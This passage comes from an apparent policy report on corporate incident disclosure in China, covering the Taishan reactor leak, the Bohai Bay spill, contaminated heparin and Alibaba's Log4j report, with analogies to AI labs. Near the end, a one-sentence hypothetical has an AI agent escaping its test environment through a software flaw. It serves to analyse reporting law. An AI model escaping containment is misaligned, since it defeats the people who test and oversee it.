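CNN also misidentified the Chinese regulator. The Taishan reactor is regulated by the National Nuclear Safety Administration, which belongs to the Ministry of Ecology and Environment. CNN called it the National Nuclear Security Administration and said it had a military role. That name and role belong to an American agency within the Department of Energy. The two agencies share the abbreviation NNSA, and the American one handles requests like the one Framatome made for help with the reactor.

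| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | EDF learns of a problem with fuel rods in unit 1 |
| Late May 2021 | Framatome contacts the US Department of Energy |
| 3 June | Framatome formally asks to provide safety assistance |
| 8 June | Framatome asks for a faster decision, citing an "imminent radiological threat" |
| 11 June | CNN asks Framatome for comment; the company acknowledges a "performance issue" |
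| 12 June | The French nuclear regulator proposes talks with its Chinese counterpart |
| 13 June (14 June in China) | CNN publishes its story |
| 16 June | China confirms that fuel rods are damaged and reports to the IAEA |
| 22 July | EDF says that in France it would shut such a reactor down |
| 30 July | CGN announces the shutdown |
| 22 August | Engineers finish unloading the fuel |
| 15 August 2022 | The reactor returns to the grid |

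EDF's account is odd. It said it had heard about the fuel rods in October 2020 but learned of the gas build-up only on Saturday 12 June 2021, according to AFP's *Nuclear reactor problem a new headache for designer and China* (2021). Framatome, its subsidiary, had described leaking gas to the US government nine days earlier. Operators normally detect damaged rods by finding gas in the water, so a company that knew about the rods should have expected the gas.

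There may be an innocent explanation. Framatome may have had to keep its customer's data from its parent company, or EDF may have meant that it learned only in June how much gas there was. But Paul Dorfman, a researcher at University College London, told AFP that the Chinese regulators and the French companies "may have acted in bad faith". Either way, Framatome, the supplier, had better information than EDF, the shareholder, or at least acted on it sooner.

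### Why a French company needed American permission

Framatome asked the United States for permission to use American technical help at Taishan, because US law restricts who may send such help abroad. This answers Nuclear Engineering International's question of why Framatome would turn to the United States for help with an EPR, a design with which Americans had no experience.

The restrictions are in US Department of Energy rules known as Part 810. The department's *PART 810 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that they apply to everyone under US jurisdiction, wherever the work takes place, and can apply to what foreign companies do in the United States. They cover services and know-how for the parts of a reactor that hold or control its primary coolant. Framatome has American and French operations, and CNN did not say which data or staff the company wanted to use.

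A company that helps countries on an approved list needs only to file a report, but China is not on that list. Section 810.6(c) of the rules offers two routes that are quicker than a full application, according to *§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

One route covers help to prevent or correct a "current or imminent radiological emergency" that seriously endangers people living off the site, if the department thinks there is no other way to deal with it. The company notifies the department in writing and may go ahead unless the department objects within 48 hours.

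The other is for ordinary safety help to an existing reactor under international safeguards. The company needs the department's written approval, which should come within 45 days under the rule. According to the department's guidance, a complicated request can take longer, and the company cannot go ahead without an answer.

For Taishan, the ordinary route was slow and likely to end in denial. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China*, officials started from a presumption of approval when a company wanted to send safety technology to a Chinese plant, but from a presumption of denial for "any transfer" to CGN, its subsidiaries or related entities. This presumption of denial was to last until the US government was satisfied with how CGN had dealt with a US criminal indictment. Taishan's operator, which was majority-owned by CGN, would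 surely have counted as a related entity.

Press reports mentioned a different restriction, CGN's place on the Entity List, which was probably the smaller obstacle. The Commerce Department had listed CGN and three of its subsidiaries in August 2019, but NucNet does not name the Taishan joint venture among them. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce move affects exports to Chinese nuclear co* explains that the licence requirement applied to foreign companies as well as American ones and covered even items of little military use. Framatome might therefore have needed a licence for some parts or software. But it sent its request to the Department of Energy under that department's own rules, and would have had to do so even if CGN had never been listed.

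### What "imminent radiological threat" meant

CNN described Framatome's request of 3 June as one for "operational safety assistance", which is the wording used for the ordinary route. A 45-day wait would have lasted until 18 July, and a request involving a CGN plant was likely to be refused.

Five days later Framatome asked the department to hurry, and changed its language. "The situation is an imminent radiological threat to the site and to the public," it wrote in its memo of 8 June. It also warned of growing risk to the "off-site population", a phrase from the emergency rule. CNN noted that an imminent radiological threat was one of only two grounds for the waiver, though the rule's wording is "emergency", not "threat". Framatome seems to have been moving its request from the 45-day route to the 48-hour one, or at least using the faster route's language to get an answer.

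This makes the phrase weak evidence about the reactor. A company that can get a permit quickly only by describing an emergency has a strong incentive to describe one. Framatome sounded much calmer in public. Its *Information related to Taishan’s reactor number 1* (2021) referred to "a performance issue" and said the plant was "operating within the safety parameters". Framatome had given CNN this wording on 11 June, three days after the memo.

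The memo should still be taken seriously, because misleading a federal department is risky for a company that regularly needs its permission. It also contained specific claims that the department could check: that the Chinese regulator had more than doubled a limit, that the reactor had reached 90 per cent of the new limit by 30 May, and that the operator might be about to ask for another increase. The public statement could have been literally true as well, since a reactor stays within its safety parameters if the regulator keeps raising them.

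CNN did not report whether the department granted the request. Framatome's experts helped unload the fuel that August, according to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2021*, but they could have done so using only French know-how.

### From a permit request to the news

Framatome wrote to one American department, but within about ten days many more people had heard. The State Department obtained the memo of 8 June and repeatedly contacted French officials and Department of Energy experts over the next two or three days. The National Security Council, which coordinates foreign policy for the president, held two meetings of deputies and then a third on Friday 11 June, chaired by its senior directors for China and for arms control. American officials also contacted the Chinese government, though they did not say how much they told it.

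By that Friday CNN was asking Framatome for comment. CNN did not name its source for the memo, but it cited several US officials who described internal meetings. The leak therefore probably came from the American side, though this is a guess. The leaker may not have cared much about reactor safety. Nicolas Mazzucchi of the Foundation for Strategic Research in Paris told AFP that the United States had "a vested interest in bashing" China's nuclear industry.

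The French regulator, ASN, proposed technical talks to the Chinese regulator on Saturday 12 June, according to ASN's *Taishan EPR* (2021). CNN had not yet published its story, but Washington had already contacted Paris and CNN had already contacted Framatome, so either contact could have prompted the proposal.

None of these governments and companies had told the public. Some at the Department of Energy had known for about two weeks, EDF had known about the rods for eight months, and the Chinese regulator had known long enough to revise a limit. One of them might eventually have made an announcement, but there is no sign that any was preparing to. The public learned of the warning because an unknown person gave Framatome's memo to a reporter. Framatome made that possible by writing the memo and sending it to the American government, whose documents sometimes leak. A company that needed an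 American licence to help a Chinese customer with AI chips might have to write a similar memo.

After CNN published its story, China took three days to confirm the damage. The plant first said only that its environmental readings were normal, and on Tuesday a foreign ministry spokesman said that Chinese nuclear plants had never had an incident that affected the environment or public health. On Wednesday 16 June the environment ministry said that about five fuel rods were probably damaged. The same day China reported "a minor fuel rod cladding failure" to the IAEA, which published the report without adding its own assessment (IAEA, 2021).

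### Which limit did the regulator raise?

The most serious accusation in CNN's story was that China's regulator had raised the acceptable limits for radiation outside the plant to avoid shutting it down. The ministry denied this. It said the regulator had approved a limit on the noble gas in the reactor's coolant, and that operators use this limit to run the plant and it had "nothing to do with" radiation outside.

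The two sides may have been describing the same decision. CNN wrote that the limits in question were "off-site dose limits", but the sentences it quoted from the memo are less clear. According to them, the operator had to comply with a regulatory limit, and shut down if it exceeded that limit, to keep off-site doses within bounds. A limit on gas in the coolant would fit that description. Doubling it would increase the risk to people outside the plant, which was the memo's complaint, without changing the legal limit on off-site doses.

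If so, the ministry refuted CNN's paraphrase but left Framatome's complaint largely unanswered. It did not dispute that the coolant limit had gone up, and it did not address the claim that the new limit was more than double the old one. S&P Global's *China's Taishan-1 reactor has five damaged fuel rods* (2021) reports that the ministry said it had approved an increase, although other reports of the same statement say only that it approved "the relevant limits".

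The memo said that the original limit was in line with the French one. If the regulator had more than doubled that limit, and the reactor was at 90 per cent of the new one, the gas had reached at least 1.8 times the level at which the plant would originally have had to shut down. EDF's later statement is consistent with this. On 22 July, EDF (2021) said that the coolant was below the thresholds "in force at the Taishan plant", which it called consistent with international practices, but that its own procedures in France would have led it to stop the reactor. Only excerpts of the memo became public, so the calculation is only as reliable as those excerpts.

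The evidence that little or nothing dangerous got out is stronger. *No leak at Taishan Nuclear Power Plant* (Chen, 2021), a report for the state-run Global Times, gives a gamma radiation reading of 155 nanograys per hour in the air around the plant on 15 June, slightly below the averages of 157 to 161 for the last three months of 2020. These readings came from the Chinese government, and the comparison does not go back to before October 2020, when the fault was first noticed. But Hong Kong and Macau also reported normal levels, Japan's 47 monitoring posts found nothing unusual, and the US government, which had read the memo, did not think the plant was at crisis level.

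### Five rods or seventy

Taishan 1 has 241 assemblies of 265 rods each, or 63,865 rods in total. The ministry estimated that five were damaged, or 0.008 per cent. It compared this with the design's assumed maximum of 0.25 per cent, or about 160 rods.

That November CRIIRAD, an independent French radiation laboratory, wrote to the head of ASN with information from a whistleblower in the nuclear industry. CRIIRAD's *Request for clarification concerning the cladding rupture incident during cycle 2* (2021) asked ASN to confirm that engineers had found a much higher number of leaking rods, about 70 in about 30 assemblies. This would be 0.11 per cent of the rods, in one assembly in eight.

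Seventy leaking rods would still be less than half of what the design allows for, so the ministry's claim to be within the design would still be true. Its estimate of five would be 14 times too low, but that would not prove the ministry lied. It made the estimate in June from measurements of the water, while the reactor was running, and more rods probably failed in the six weeks before the shutdown. The IAEA's average would predict about one leaking rod in a core this size, so even five was high, and 70 would have been extraordinary.

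The whistleblower also said the cause was water flowing unevenly into the bottom of the reactor vessel, which made the assemblies vibrate and broke the springs that hold the rods in place. CRIIRAD worried that this was a flaw in the EPR design itself. If so, it could affect the reactor EDF was building at Flamanville in France and other EPRs elsewhere.

EDF's findings partly agree with the whistleblower's account. In its annual document for 2021, EDF said that small parts holding the rods in place had broken, and that the rods had then worn through near the bottom. It suggested changing how the parts are made and using a different technology to hold the rods. It also mentioned a separate problem at the edge of the core related to the flow of water. The whistleblower therefore seems to have been right about the broken springs, but EDF did not endorse the claim about the vessel's design or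 give a number of damaged rods that would confirm or refute the figure of 70.

When the Taishan reactor restarted after more than a year offline, its operator had not disclosed what caused the damage or how extensive it was, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese EPR resumes power supply after extended outage* (2022). Most of what the public knows about the cause came from France, where EDF had to explain what the fault meant for Flamanville.

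The French regulator, ASN, was also interested in the case because of Flamanville. The Chinese regulator presented the case on 16 June to a working group of countries with EPRs, and held remote technical meetings with ASN later that year. ASN (2023) reported that an ASN delegation visited Taishan in November 2023 and discussed the fuel with the operator. ASN had no authority over a reactor in Guangdong, but it could ask questions because it was deciding whether to let a similar one start up in France. The Chinese side had reasons to answer, since the two countries' companies were building EPRs together in Britain.

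### Did publicity bring the shutdown forward?

CGN said that the damage was still within the permitted range and that the reactor could have kept operating. It said it had decided to shut the reactor down, after "full communication between Chinese and French technical personnel", to find the cause and replace the fuel. It did not present the shutdown as a response to pressure.

If that is true, the owners gave up a lot of electricity, since a 1,750-megawatt reactor produces 42 gigawatt-hours a day at full power, for a repair that no rule required. Until June they had chosen to keep the reactor running, and according to Framatome the regulator had helped by raising the limit. They shut it down less than seven weeks after CNN's story.

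Publicity probably contributed to this. Another increase in the limit would have been awkward after the ministry had said publicly that everything was under control. China had also been criticising Japan over its plans for waste water from Fukushima, and Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told AFP that Beijing now faced a challenge "to explain the facts to its population". Publicity also changed EDF's position. If nobody had known about the problem, EDF would hardly have announced that it would shut down its partner's reactor if it were in France.

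But the fuel was getting worse anyway. The reactor was at 90 per cent of the limit on 30 May and would soon have needed either a shutdown or another increase in the limit. EDF also seems to have changed its view in response to the data. On 14 June its spokesman called it "premature" to talk of stopping the reactor. By the board meeting of 22 July, EDF had analysed the operator's figures and concluded that the damage was still developing. Even then, an EDF executive told reporters that the situation was "not urgent", according to AFP's *France would have shut reactor after Taishan-style fault* (2021). There was also some private pressure before the story ran, since ASN had approached the Chinese regulator the previous day.

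CRIIRAD said the shutdown came about six months before the planned end of the fuel cycle, when the operator would have had to open the reactor and replace fuel anyway. Public exposure of the problem can therefore have brought the shutdown forward by about six months at most, and more probably by weeks or a few months.

### Who had a duty to tell

US officials told CNN that if the Chinese public had been at risk, treaties on nuclear accidents would have required the United States to disclose the risk. The officials did not name a treaty, and the most obvious one does not support their claim.

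Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in 1986, a few months after the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union had been slow to admit. China and the United States have both joined it. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The country responsible for the reactor must promptly tell the IAEA and any countries that could be affected. Countries can choose to report lesser accidents.

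Taishan almost certainly did not meet this threshold. The damaged rods leaked into the reactor's own cooling water, and the nearest large populations outside the province, in Hong Kong and Macau, are on Chinese territory. China's report to the IAEA on 16 June therefore looks voluntary, and it came only after CNN's story. Even in a real accident, the duty to notify would have fallen on China, not on a third country that had read a supplier's memo. The convention requires governments to tell each other and the IAEA, but not the public, so the warning it requires is private in the sense used here.

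Framatome had no duty under the convention either, since the convention binds only states. The company gave the US government information because it needed something in return.

Framatome does not seem to have suffered much as a result. Yicai (2025) reported that in November 2025 Framatome won orders from CGN and another state nuclear company for fuel, control-system parts and technical services. CGN may have forgiven the memo, or it may have had little choice, because it runs two reactors that Framatome designed. Framatome had also never accused anyone in public, and it would not discuss the letter's contents when reporters asked.

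## Two contrasting cases: the Bohai Bay oil spill and contaminated heparin

Fonterra and Framatome each told a government about trouble at a plant run by a Chinese company. The Penglai 19-3 oil field in Bohai Bay, off northeastern China, was instead run by the foreign partner, the American company ConocoPhillips. When oil began to leak there in June 2011, ConocoPhillips reported it to the Chinese authorities, but neither the company nor the authorities told the public for almost a month.

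Three years earlier, contaminated heparin, a blood thinner whose active ingredient came from China, had made hundreds of patients in the United States ill. An American company owned part of the plant that supplied the ingredient, but doctors and disease investigators, not the company, discovered the problem.

### An oil leak with the foreign partner in charge

ConocoPhillips owned 49 per cent of Penglai 19-3, China's largest offshore oil field, and the state company CNOOC owned 51 per cent, according to AP's *ConocoPhillips Defends Response to China Oil Leaks*. ConocoPhillips was a minority owner, as Fonterra was at Sanlu, but it could see far more than Fonterra because its own staff ran the platforms and kept the logs.

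Oil companies often pump water into a reservoir to push the oil out. The rock layers under Penglai were at different pressures, so the operator was supposed to inject water into each layer separately. A Chinese government geologist said that ConocoPhillips had injected it into all of them at once, according to Zhengzhou Evening News' *康菲员工：就是骗你的* (2011). On 2 June, the company's log for well B23 showed water injection rising from about 3,700 barrels to more than 6,000 while the pressure in the well fell. This should have been taken as a warning, because water that goes in without raising the pressure is probably escaping.

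Two days later, staff saw an oil sheen on the sea near Platform B. On 17 June, oil and gas began bubbling up near Platform C, about two miles away, where a crew was drilling. ConocoPhillips sealed the second leak within 48 hours.

### The regulator already knew

ConocoPhillips defended its reporting of the leaks, saying in *Update on Bohai Bay oil cleanup and production curtailment* (2011) that it had promptly notified both the relevant authorities and CNOOC. At a joint news conference on 6 July, managers of the two companies said they had informed the authorities on the day they found each leak.

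This is probably true. The State Oceanic Administration, the national agency that oversaw the field, answered its critics by saying it had passed its monitoring results to other departments "within a certain scope". That November, UPI's *China faults ConocoPhillips for Bohai* (2011) reported that the agency had found the company late in reporting the leak. But the passages UPI quoted from the agency's statement are about slowness in dealing with the leak, and Wang's *Bohai oil spill caused by illegal operation* (2011) also describes the finding as one of late response. ConocoPhillips may have missed the warning in B23's log, but there is little sign that it hid the oil from the regulator.

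Going over the heads of local officials, as New Zealand did in the Sanlu case, would have achieved nothing in Bohai Bay, because a national agency knew about the spill before Shandong province did. Zhou and Zhao (2011) report in *Oil firm stands by leak response* that an official at Shandong's oceanic and fishery department said the department received no information until late June. It began monitoring only then, and the official complained that samples collected so long after a spill reveal little about the real pollution.

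### How the public found out

On 17 June a man who said he had taken part in marine rescue work wrote about the spill on his page on QQ, Tencent's messaging service, according to CBS News' *China's Secret Oil Spill and the Power of Weibo*. Four days later someone posted on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter: "Two wells at a Bohai oil field have been leaking for two days". By then Platform B had been leaking for 17 days.

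Environmentalists and journalists noticed the Weibo post, and many reporters asked CNOOC about it but got no answer. The newspaper Southern Weekend, which had been unable to publish its Sanlu story in 2008, confirmed the leak through other sources and reported it on 30 June. CNOOC admitted the incident the next day, 27 days after the first leak. According to the environmentalist Ma Jun in *Transparency test in the Bohai Sea*, ConocoPhillips spoke to the media only after the State Oceanic Administration held its first briefing on 5 July.

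The companies and officials said they had needed time to establish the facts. CNOOC's executive vice president, Chen Bi, told reporters that it took a long time to be certain where the oil was coming from. But CBS News reported that ConocoPhillips found the source on 12 June, which leaves almost three weeks unexplained. *Oil Spill Watchdog Has No Teeth* (Zhong and Chen, 2011) cites a source inside the State Oceanic Administration who gave a different reason, that nobody had agreed on the cause. Ma Jun persuasively answered this sort of argument by pointing out that the agency could have announced the leak at once and said it was still investigating the cause.

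Outsiders could in principle have caught the leak earlier. A satellite radar image from 11 June shows what look like oil slicks spreading from two platforms, six days before ConocoPhillips reported a leak at the second, according to SkyTruth's *Bohai Bay Oil Spills, China* (2011). SkyTruth, an American group that studies satellite images, warned that some apparent slicks on radar are only patches of calm water, so the image does not prove that the second leak began early. The group obtained the image only after the story had broken, because nobody had known to look before then.

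Publicity changed how the authorities behaved. On 12 July another CNOOC field in the same sea leaked a little oil, and the State Oceanic Administration announced it within 12 hours. The next day the agency ordered ConocoPhillips to stop production at the two platforms and publish information about its own leak. Ma Jun believed that no Chinese government department had ever told a polluter to publish such information.

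### What ConocoPhillips stood to lose

The legal penalty was small. An official at the agency's regional branch spoke of a minimum fine of about $30,000, according to The Tech's *China acknowledges spill from northeastern oil rig* (2011), a reprint of a New York Times story. The company lost far more from closing the two platforms, which cut its output by about 17,000 barrels of oil a day. At the American oil price that July, roughly $97 a barrel, the lost sales were worth about $1.6 million a day. ConocoPhillips also faced claims from fishermen, and the size of the claims depended on what had caused the leak and how much oil had escaped.

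The company's first account favoured it on both points. It said the oil at Platform B was seeping from a natural fault in the seabed. Zhong and Chen noted that this explanation could have cut the compensation dramatically. The regulator rejected the explanation but lacked the staff, technology and money to investigate alone, so for a while it had to keep asking ConocoPhillips for the real cause. In November a team from seven government bodies concluded that the company had broken its own development plan for the field. CNOOC's *Joint Investigation Team Announced the Investigation Conclusions on Penglai 19-3 Oil Spill* (2011) repeated the finding that its American partner had failed to act after obvious signs of an accident.

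Estimates of the spill's size also grew. In July ConocoPhillips put the total at 1,500 barrels of oil and drilling fluid. By September its figure was about 700 barrels of oil and 2,500 of drilling mud, and in December a spokesperson put the total at 3,345 barrels, according to Wayne Ma (2011), in *Conoco*. UPI cited an analysis by Chinese and Hawaiian researchers that put the spill above 7,000 tons, or very roughly 50,000 barrels. Even that would be far less than the millions of barrels spilled in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. The official estimate of the polluted area rose from 840 square kilometres in July to 6,200 in November.

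ConocoPhillips and CNOOC settled with the government in 2012. In January, ConocoPhillips agreed to pay 1 billion yuan to fishermen and put another 100 million towards fish stocks (ConocoPhillips, 2012). CNOOC would pay 250 million, according to *ConocoPhillips to pay $158 million damages for oil spill* (Cao and Zhao, 2012). A second ConocoPhillips announcement gives the terms of an April agreement.

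| Agreement | ConocoPhillips | CNOOC |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012, Ministry of Agriculture | about $176 million | about $40 million |
| April 2012, State Oceanic Administration | $191 million | $76 million |
| Total | about $367 million | about $116 million |

ConocoPhillips owned just under half of the field and paid about three-quarters of the bill. Its payments came to around $110,000 for every barrel it said it had spilled.

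Ma Jun argued that openness serves a company's interest because it reduces the risk of large payouts, but that seems doubtful in this case. The investigators faulted ConocoPhillips for how it ran the field and how slowly it stopped the leaks, and it would have owed money for both whenever the news came out.

The company also had little reason to call its home government. Unlike Fonterra and Framatome, it wanted nothing from a government outside China, and more publicity at home could only help people sue. Some fishermen did sue in Texas, where a federal court dismissed the case, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ConocoPhillips lawsuit re oil spill in China*.

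ConocoPhillips' presence may also have helped the story spread by giving the Chinese press a foreigner to criticise. CBS News suggested that Weibo's censors might let through complaints about Western companies. In September state television reported that a ConocoPhillips worker had told its reporter over a ship's radio, "We're just lying to you", which the company denied. But a foreign culprit cannot be the whole explanation, because Chinese newspapers also attacked CNOOC and the regulator. In an editorial, the Global Times asked whether the regulator was a serious watchdog or an over-protective parent, according to AFP's *Anger mounts in China over oil spill* (2011).

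### How American hospitals noticed bad heparin

Doctors give heparin to stop blood from clotting during heart surgery and dialysis. Manufacturers extract it from the lining of pigs' intestines. In China, unregulated family workshops often did the first stage of this work, according to PBS (2008). Changzhou SPL, a plant in eastern China, bought the crude heparin and refined it. Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL), a Wisconsin company that owned part of the plant, sold the refined heparin to the American company Baxter, which sold the finished drug to hospitals.

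In November 2007, dialysis patients in the United States began to have sudden reactions that looked allergic. Their blood pressure dropped, and some struggled to breathe. Early in 2008, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) investigated and found that most of these patients had received Baxter's heparin, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Heparin* (2012).

The CDC's investigators alerted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, on 9 January. The first recall began on 17 January, according to the Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Counterfeit Heparin Blamed for Worldwide Deaths*, and Baxter widened it in February. At that point nobody knew what was wrong with the drug. Even so, the first recall came eight days after the alert, whereas Sanlu's customers waited 40 days for a recall after its board had identified the poison.

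### A contaminant that passed the test

The standard test for heparin measured how well a sample prevented clotting. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* explains that the test relied on the assumption that an impure sample would be weaker and so fail. The contaminant also prevented clotting, so the adulterated drug passed. Milk adulterated with melamine had passed its protein test in much the same way.

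BioPharm International reported that FDA scientists tested 28 samples from the Changzhou plant and found a heparin-like substance in 20 of them. The substance made up 5 to 20 per cent of the ingredient. To identify it, several laboratories used methods that examine a molecule's structure rather than its effect on blood. One was nuclear magnetic resonance, which measures the signals a sample's atoms give off in a strong magnetic field.

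The substance was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate. Chondroitin sulfate occurs naturally in cartilage, but somebody had chemically attached extra sulfate groups to it, which made it behave like heparin. *A New Approach for Heparin Standardization* notes that the altered compound does not exist in nature, which led scientists to conclude that the contamination was deliberate. The motive was probably money, since heparin cost nearly 100 times as much to make.

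### How many people it killed

By mid-March 2008 the FDA had received reports of 46 deaths and 785 adverse reactions among people who had used heparin. It later cited 81 deaths, according to Scientific American. The USP, which sets American standards for medicines, mentions nearly 150 reported deaths, and *Heparin Mimetics* gives 246.

These figures differ partly because contaminated heparin did not necessarily cause every death that followed a dose of heparin. Many of the patients were already seriously ill. Millions of people in the United States probably received the contaminated drug, according to Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2014) in *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*, and some of them would have died that winter even without it.

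The Chinese authorities questioned whether the contaminant had caused the reactions. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said in April that "our Chinese colleagues are skeptical that such a link has been established", BioPharm International reported.

Evidence from one hospital in Brazil gives this objection some support. Patients there received heparin that was about 5 per cent contaminant, and none had an allergic reaction or a sudden fall in blood pressure, according to *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs*. But laboratory tests showed that the contaminant in those batches could no longer trigger the reaction, perhaps because it had lost some of its sulfate in transit or storage.

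The evidence that the contaminant was dangerous is stronger. The contaminant sets off a chain of reactions in blood that produces bradykinin, a substance that lowers blood pressure by widening blood vessels. *The effect of increasing the sulfation level of chondroitin sulfate* describes how it caused a marked fall in blood pressure in rats and pigs, and how a drug that blocks bradykinin prevented the fall. The Chinese officials' argument was reasonable when applied to any individual death, but it was a poor argument against the contaminant being dangerous.

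### What the American companies and the FDA missed

The FDA should have inspected Changzhou SPL in 2004, when the plant began making the refined ingredient and Baxter applied to use it as a supplier. It did not because of an error in identifying the plant, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *FDA inspection program under scrutiny*. FDA inspectors first went there in February 2008, after patients had died. The FDA then said in a warning letter that the plant used unclean tanks, took raw material from unacceptable vendors and had no way to remove impurities.

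SPL owned part of the plant, so it was better placed than the FDA to notice these faults, but it may not have known about the contaminant. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* compared crude and finished heparin and found that somebody had added the contaminants in the first stages of production. The crude heparin may therefore have been adulterated before it reached Changzhou, and it would have passed the usual test both there and in Wisconsin.

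SPL was still slow to investigate contamination afterwards. According to Fierce Pharma's *FDA probes SPL over contaminated heparin*, a customer complained in October 2008 that it had found traces of the same contaminant in a batch of heparin, but SPL did not begin its own inquiry until September 2009. The FDA thought this batch posed no significant risk to the public. By the time of the complaint, the whole industry knew about the contaminant, yet the customer found it before SPL, the plant's part-owner, did.

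Like ConocoPhillips, SPL and Baxter also faced possible liability. According to the blog Health Care Renewal, lawyers who won a case against them for a dead patient's estate said the companies' internal records called the crude heparin "the cheap stuff". This is the winning side's description, so it deserves some caution, but a company with such records has little reason to volunteer them.

The FDA could take some steps without anyone's cooperation in China. In March it issued an import alert for Changzhou SPL's heparin. Nelson (2008) told a congressional hearing that the agency had also helped trace contaminated heparin from about 12 Chinese sources to manufacturers in 11 countries. But it could not find out who had made the fake ingredient. Four years later, Pew Charitable Trusts wrote that nobody had identified or punished the people responsible.

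### Blame and exports

The Bohai Bay spill shows that a foreign partner can know all about an incident and still keep quiet. This is because the partner that knows most about an operation is often the one running it, and will share the blame if it goes wrong. Fonterra and Framatome could each describe the problem as somebody else's. A foreign company whose own engineers had set up a Chinese AI developer's systems might find that harder.

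The heparin contamination came to light even though no business partner reported it, because the product harmed people in a country where doctors could report the harm and a regulator could order tests. Discovery of this kind depends on the exported product itself causing harm. If every batch had behaved like the Brazilian ones, the contamination might have gone unnoticed for years. Foreign researchers can likewise test a Chinese AI model that anyone can download, but an accident during its training may leave no trace in the finished model.

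## What the law lets a company report, and the Log4j case of 2021

Outsiders may learn of an accident during AI training only if someone who knows about it tells them, and a careful company will ask its lawyers what it may say, and to whom, before it reports anything.

In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told an American foundation about a dangerous software flaw. A month later China's industry ministry penalised his employer. Its complaint was that the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry, rather than that it had reported the flaw abroad.

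### The flaw in Log4j

Log4j is free software, maintained by the non-profit Apache Software Foundation, that records what a program is doing. Programmers build it into their products, so it ended up in televisions, cameras and the servers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to the South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug*.

The flaw was in a feature that let Log4j treat part of a message as an instruction to fetch something from another computer. An attacker could type such an instruction into any field that the server recorded, such as a user name. Log4j would then fetch a program from the attacker's machine and run it, which could give the attacker control of the server.

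Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud's security team emailed Apache about the Log4j flaw on 24 November. An official patch came out on 6 December, though attackers had probably begun using the flaw before then, SecurityWeek reported. The flaw became public on 9 December. That same day, a third party, not Alibaba, told China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about it, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. The ministry therefore learned of the flaw 15 days after Apache did.

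On 22 December Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing cyber threat information. The ministry would then decide whether to resume the partnership based on the company's internal reforms, according to Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud*. The ministry made no public statement, but the 21st Century Business Herald, a Chinese newspaper, reported on a notice that gave its reasons. In ZDNet's translation, Alibaba Cloud had "failed to report to the telecommunications authorities in a timely manner" and had not effectively supported the ministry's work on threats and vulnerabilities.

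According to the South China Morning Post, Alibaba Cloud said the next day that its engineer had followed industry norms in asking Apache for help, and that it had not shared the information in time because it had not at first realised how severe the flaw was.

### Did Alibaba break a rule?

The industry ministry, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the national internet regulator) and the Ministry of Public Security issued the rule on 12 July 2021, and it took effect on 1 September, according to Duan and Xie, two lawyers who analysed it. It covers flaws in "network products" (hardware and software that connect to a network). A company that provides such a product must fix any flaw it learns of and help users protect themselves, according to Mok's (2021) *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. The company must also report the flaw to the ministry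 within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. If that deadline applied to Chen's discovery, it expired no later than 26 November.

The reporting requirement may not have applied to Alibaba, because Log4j belonged to Apache. The South China Morning Post reported that the regulation requires companies to report flaws in their own software but only "encourages" them to report flaws in other people's. On that reading, Alibaba broke no rule, although it didn't do what the regulation encouraged.

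Other readings of the regulation are less favorable to Alibaba. A cloud company of its size almost certainly sold services that contained Log4j, so the flaw was arguably in its own products too. Under the regulation, a provider that finds a flawed component must immediately notify the component's maker, which Chen did. But the same article contains the two-day duty to tell the ministry. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, describes that duty more broadly, as one that falls on "network operators", a term that would cover nearly any company that runs a network.

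The reported notice does not make clear which reading the ministry preferred. According to the law firm Garrigues, a supplier that fails to fix or report a flaw can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, but none of the press reports mentions a fine. The ministry instead withdrew a privilege, which it could do without showing that Alibaba had broken any rule.

Telling Apache was lawful. Article 9 of the regulation bars people who find or collect flaws from giving undisclosed ones to organisations or individuals outside China, but it allows them to tell the provider of the flawed product, which for Log4j was Apache. Article 6 encourages them to do so, as HackerOne notes. So Alibaba lost the partnership because it left the ministry out, and the reported notice contains no objection to the email to Apache.

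The ministry had a practical reason to care about timing. If Alibaba had reported the flaw by 26 November, the ministry would have known about it for ten days before the patch appeared. The ministry could have used that time to protect Chinese networks, and anyone in the government who wanted to break into foreign networks could have used it too.

The exemption for the maker is narrow, which limits what a laboratory could report after an AI incident. Suppose an agent at a Chinese laboratory escapes its test environment through an unknown flaw in an American company's software. The laboratory could tell that company. It could not lawfully pass the undisclosed flaw to a foreign investor, to the US government, or to a foreign cloud host whose own product was not at fault. It might describe the escape and leave out the flaw, but a description detailed enough to be useful could easily reveal the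 flaw.

The regulation also restricts what platforms that collect flaws can publish. According to Garrigues, they must generally wait until a fix exists, must leave out the details, and need government approval to publish anything during important events. The reported ban on food-safety stories during the 2008 Olympics worked in much the same way. Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists the regulation as still in force.

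### What a company may send abroad

Fonterra and Framatome acted under looser Chinese laws than a foreign partner would face today. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law took effect on 10 June 2021, two days after Framatome's memo about an "imminent radiological threat". The Data Security Law and the rule on software flaws both took effect on 1 September.

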